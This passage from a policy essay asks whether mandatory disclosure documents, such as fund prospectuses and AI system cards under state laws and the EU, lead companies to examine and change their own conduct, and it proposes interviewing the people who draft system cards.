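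A portfolio manager who drifts from the strategy described in a fund's disclosure document can expect a visit from a lawyer. Updating the document each year also brings together staff who might otherwise rarely compare notes, and makes them check whether it still matches what the fund does. Eric Orts argues more generally, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, that having to produce information can lead a company to examine itself.

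Lytton and Tucker chose interviewees with direct experience of the process, who have reason to think their work is worthwhile. The interviews also can't show how often funds would have misbehaved without the documents. More importantly, the lawyers had power because they were backed by a federal regulator and private lawsuits. The state AI laws give the people who write system cards much weaker backing.

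There is limited evidence of the same effect at AI companies. Anthropic found weaknesses in its own arguments by writing its pilot safety case, which it did voluntarily. A detailed EU Model Report might require similar work, but a three-sentence summary would not.

Whether reports change what companies do depends largely on whether the people who write them can delay a release when they find a gap. Chief executives had to sign off on the pollution figures, but an executive's signature is not among the eleven items in the state AI laws. Interviews with the people who draft system cards, modeled on Lytton and Tucker's, could establish how often a draft has led a company to repeat a test, strengthen a safeguard or postpone a launch.
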